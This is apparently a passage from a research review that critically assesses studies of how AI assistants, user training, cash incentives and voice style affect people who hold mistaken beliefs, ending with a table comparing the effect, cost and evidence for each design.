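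However, the groups were not really comparable. Ross and colleagues required a gap of at least three levels between the chatbot and a mismatched user. On a seven-level scale like the one in their first experiment, a chatbot can be three levels too simple only for people who rate themselves 4 or higher. The group that got simple arguments was therefore more sophisticated, and sophisticated people had been harder to persuade in the first experiment whatever the chatbot did. That 23-point difference could account for much of the 28.7 points. The researchers also excluded 56% of the matched group but only 20% of the group that got simple arguments, for reasons such as failing attention checks or sending too few relevant messages. The people who remained in the matched group may have been unusually engaged.

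The second experiment, which compared different instructions, gives stronger evidence about misinformed users. A chatbot instructed to correct the misconception reduced belief by 49 points more than an unrelated task did. A chatbot instructed only to discuss the belief had no significant effect on average belief, but it entrenched more people, with entrenchment defined as moving at least 5 points further towards the misconception (27.6%, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task). Writing down their reasons without a chatbot also entrenched some people, but significantly fewer than the discussion chatbot did. The exclusions were uneven here too. Ross and colleagues kept 76% of the people with the corrective chatbot and at least 95% of every other group, so the 49-point estimate may be somewhat too high.

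These results seem to conflict with the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, in which an AI told to inform people did about as well as one told to persuade them. The likely explanation is that GPT-4o didn't reliably identify the financial misconceptions as false. When Ross and colleagues asked it about each statement five times, its ratings of some misconceptions ranged from agreement to disagreement. A model that reliably identifies misconceptions as false might correct people without special instructions.

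### Training in reasoning

Training could help users who lack the skills to judge or improve what an assistant gives them. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) tested training and AI access in one experiment with 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan. Students had to recommend, in up to 180 words, how the university's merchandise shop could attract more alumni. Some could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o, some first played a short game that taught causal reasoning, some had both and some had neither. The game taught students to explain why an idea should work and to say what would show that it doesn't.

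OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had a large part in the study. Of the 12 authors, two work for the company, one worked there during the project and one was its paid contractor.

Access to ChatGPT raised students' scores by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from 2.09 in the group with neither ChatGPT nor training. About half of that increase remained after the researchers controlled for features such as writing style and the number of ideas. The training didn't raise scores, with or without ChatGPT, but it made the ideas within each answer more varied, by about half a standard deviation. This benefit persisted when students also had ChatGPT. The graders tended to give lower marks to unusual answers, which may be why the training didn't improve scores.

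OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes its result as closing an expertise gap. This claim rests mainly on the finding that students with ChatGPT wrote recommendations more like those of three experts. The main results don't compare stronger and weaker students, so they can't show whether the gap between students narrowed. Asirvatham and colleagues also say they can't tell whether students learned anything or merely obtained better text.

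The trial's effective sample was small, because the researchers assigned 13 whole classes rather than individual students. Differences between classes are unlikely to explain an effect as large as ChatGPT's, but the trial could easily have missed a small effect of training. The game also didn't teach students to question a chatbot or check its answers, so the trial provides little evidence about courses that do. There is better evidence for having the assistant coach students with hints instead of answers, at least for preventing the harm that ready-made answers did to later exam scores.

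### Paying people to be accurate

Some people could avoid mistakes by trying harder. *Fighting Misinformation with Artificial Intelligence — and Maybe Cash* (Nagelhout, 2025) describes a study in which Max Lu and Bertrand Schneider at Harvard tested whether money would help. They asked 300 people to judge whether news headlines were accurate. Some received $1 for taking part and others had a chance to win $250. Some could also open an AI analysis of each headline's credibility.

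The larger financial incentive alone made people worse at judging headlines, because they became more likely to doubt true ones and no better at spotting false ones. The AI analysis alone brought no noticeable improvement, but people who had both the analysis and the larger incentive did better than those with neither. The analysis probably did so little by itself partly because many people ignored it. A quarter of those with access never opened it, and people gave nearly half of their answers without it. Some said they preferred to rely on their own judgement, and others distrusted the AI.

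Small payments for accuracy have worked without AI in other experiments. According to the University of Cambridge, offering people up to a dollar for judging headlines correctly made them 31% better at telling true news from false. *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026), an experiment with posts containing images, also found that incentives improved people's judgements and made them check more. It offered a badge or $1 per post, either for judging the post correctly or just for running an image search. Paying people to check might suit users who feel sure of a false belief, because they have no other reason to look. Lu and Schneider's published account doesn't separate people by skill or initial belief, so we can't tell who benefited from the combination.

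### Human-like and machine-like voices

A spoken answer may seem more trustworthy when the voice sounds human, which could make an assistant's agreement more reassuring to somebody who is wrong. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What's the Difference?* with 81 people, who each read eight descriptions of symptoms. For each one, they chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence, then heard a recorded recommendation, supposedly from an AI, and chose again. Half of the recommendations agreed with the person's first choice. The voice was expressive, with breaths and hesitations, in half of the recordings, and flat and synthetic in the rest.

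The voice made no detectable difference to how often people changed their diagnosis or how confident they were. They changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. On a seven-point scale, their confidence rose by 0.96 points after agreement and fell by 0.09 after contradiction. The results rule out all but a small effect of voice on confidence, but a fairly large effect on changes of diagnosis remains possible. Participants found the expressive voice warmer and more trustworthy but rated both voices as rather artificial, so a more convincing voice might have had an effect.

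Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the uneven changes in confidence as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. But an unbiased person could respond the same way. Suppose someone is 60% sure of one diagnosis, gives the other two 20% each, and thinks the AI is right 75% of the time. If the AI agrees, they should become 90% sure. If it names another diagnosis, they should switch to that one and be 60% sure of it. Their stated confidence therefore rises by 30 percentage points after agreement and stays the same after contradiction.

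The researchers found a similar difference among people who kept their first diagnosis, but those people may have kept it because they trusted the AI less. The experiment also had no right answers, so it can't show whether agreement mostly reassured people who were wrong. It does suggest that what an assistant says matters much more than how human it sounds.

### Effect, cost and help for people who start out wrong

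The effects in the table are on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared directly.

| Design | Measured effect | Main cost | Evidence on people who start out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 8, 3.2 and 1.9 points more accurate than AI advice for low, middle and high performers | A second person in 20% to 49% of cases | Corrects more wrong answers, but doesn't change the person's belief |
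| Chatbot instructed to correct a misconception | Belief 49 points lower on a 200-point scale | Someone has to identify the misconception first | Direct, but from people who all held a misconception |
| Arguments at or above the user's level | About 29 points more correction than simpler arguments | The assistant has to know the user's level | Direct, but the groups differed |
| Causal-reasoning training | No gain in score, more varied ideas | A short class exercise | None |
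| Cash with AI analysis | Better than neither | A $250 prize | None |
| Machine-like voice | No detectable difference | Almost nothing | None, because there were no right answers |

The tree has the best evidence of helping weak performers in an organisation that makes the same kind of decision many times, such as a hospital reading scans. It doesn't suit someone alone at home with a chatbot, who has no second person to ask. Debate doesn't need a second person, but it helped mainly by stopping people from giving up right answers. The tree mainly helps people who start out wrong, and it does some harm to those who start out right.

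The corrective chatbot had the largest effect on misinformed users, but its instructions told it in advance that the user was wrong. An ordinary assistant has to judge whether the user is wrong. If it simply argued against whatever people believed, it would also talk some informed users out of correct beliefs. A safer instruction would be to contradict users only when the evidence is against them. The accuracy-first instruction that Naveed and Fain tested comes close to this and takes almost no effort to add, but their participants discussed policies with no agreed right answer.
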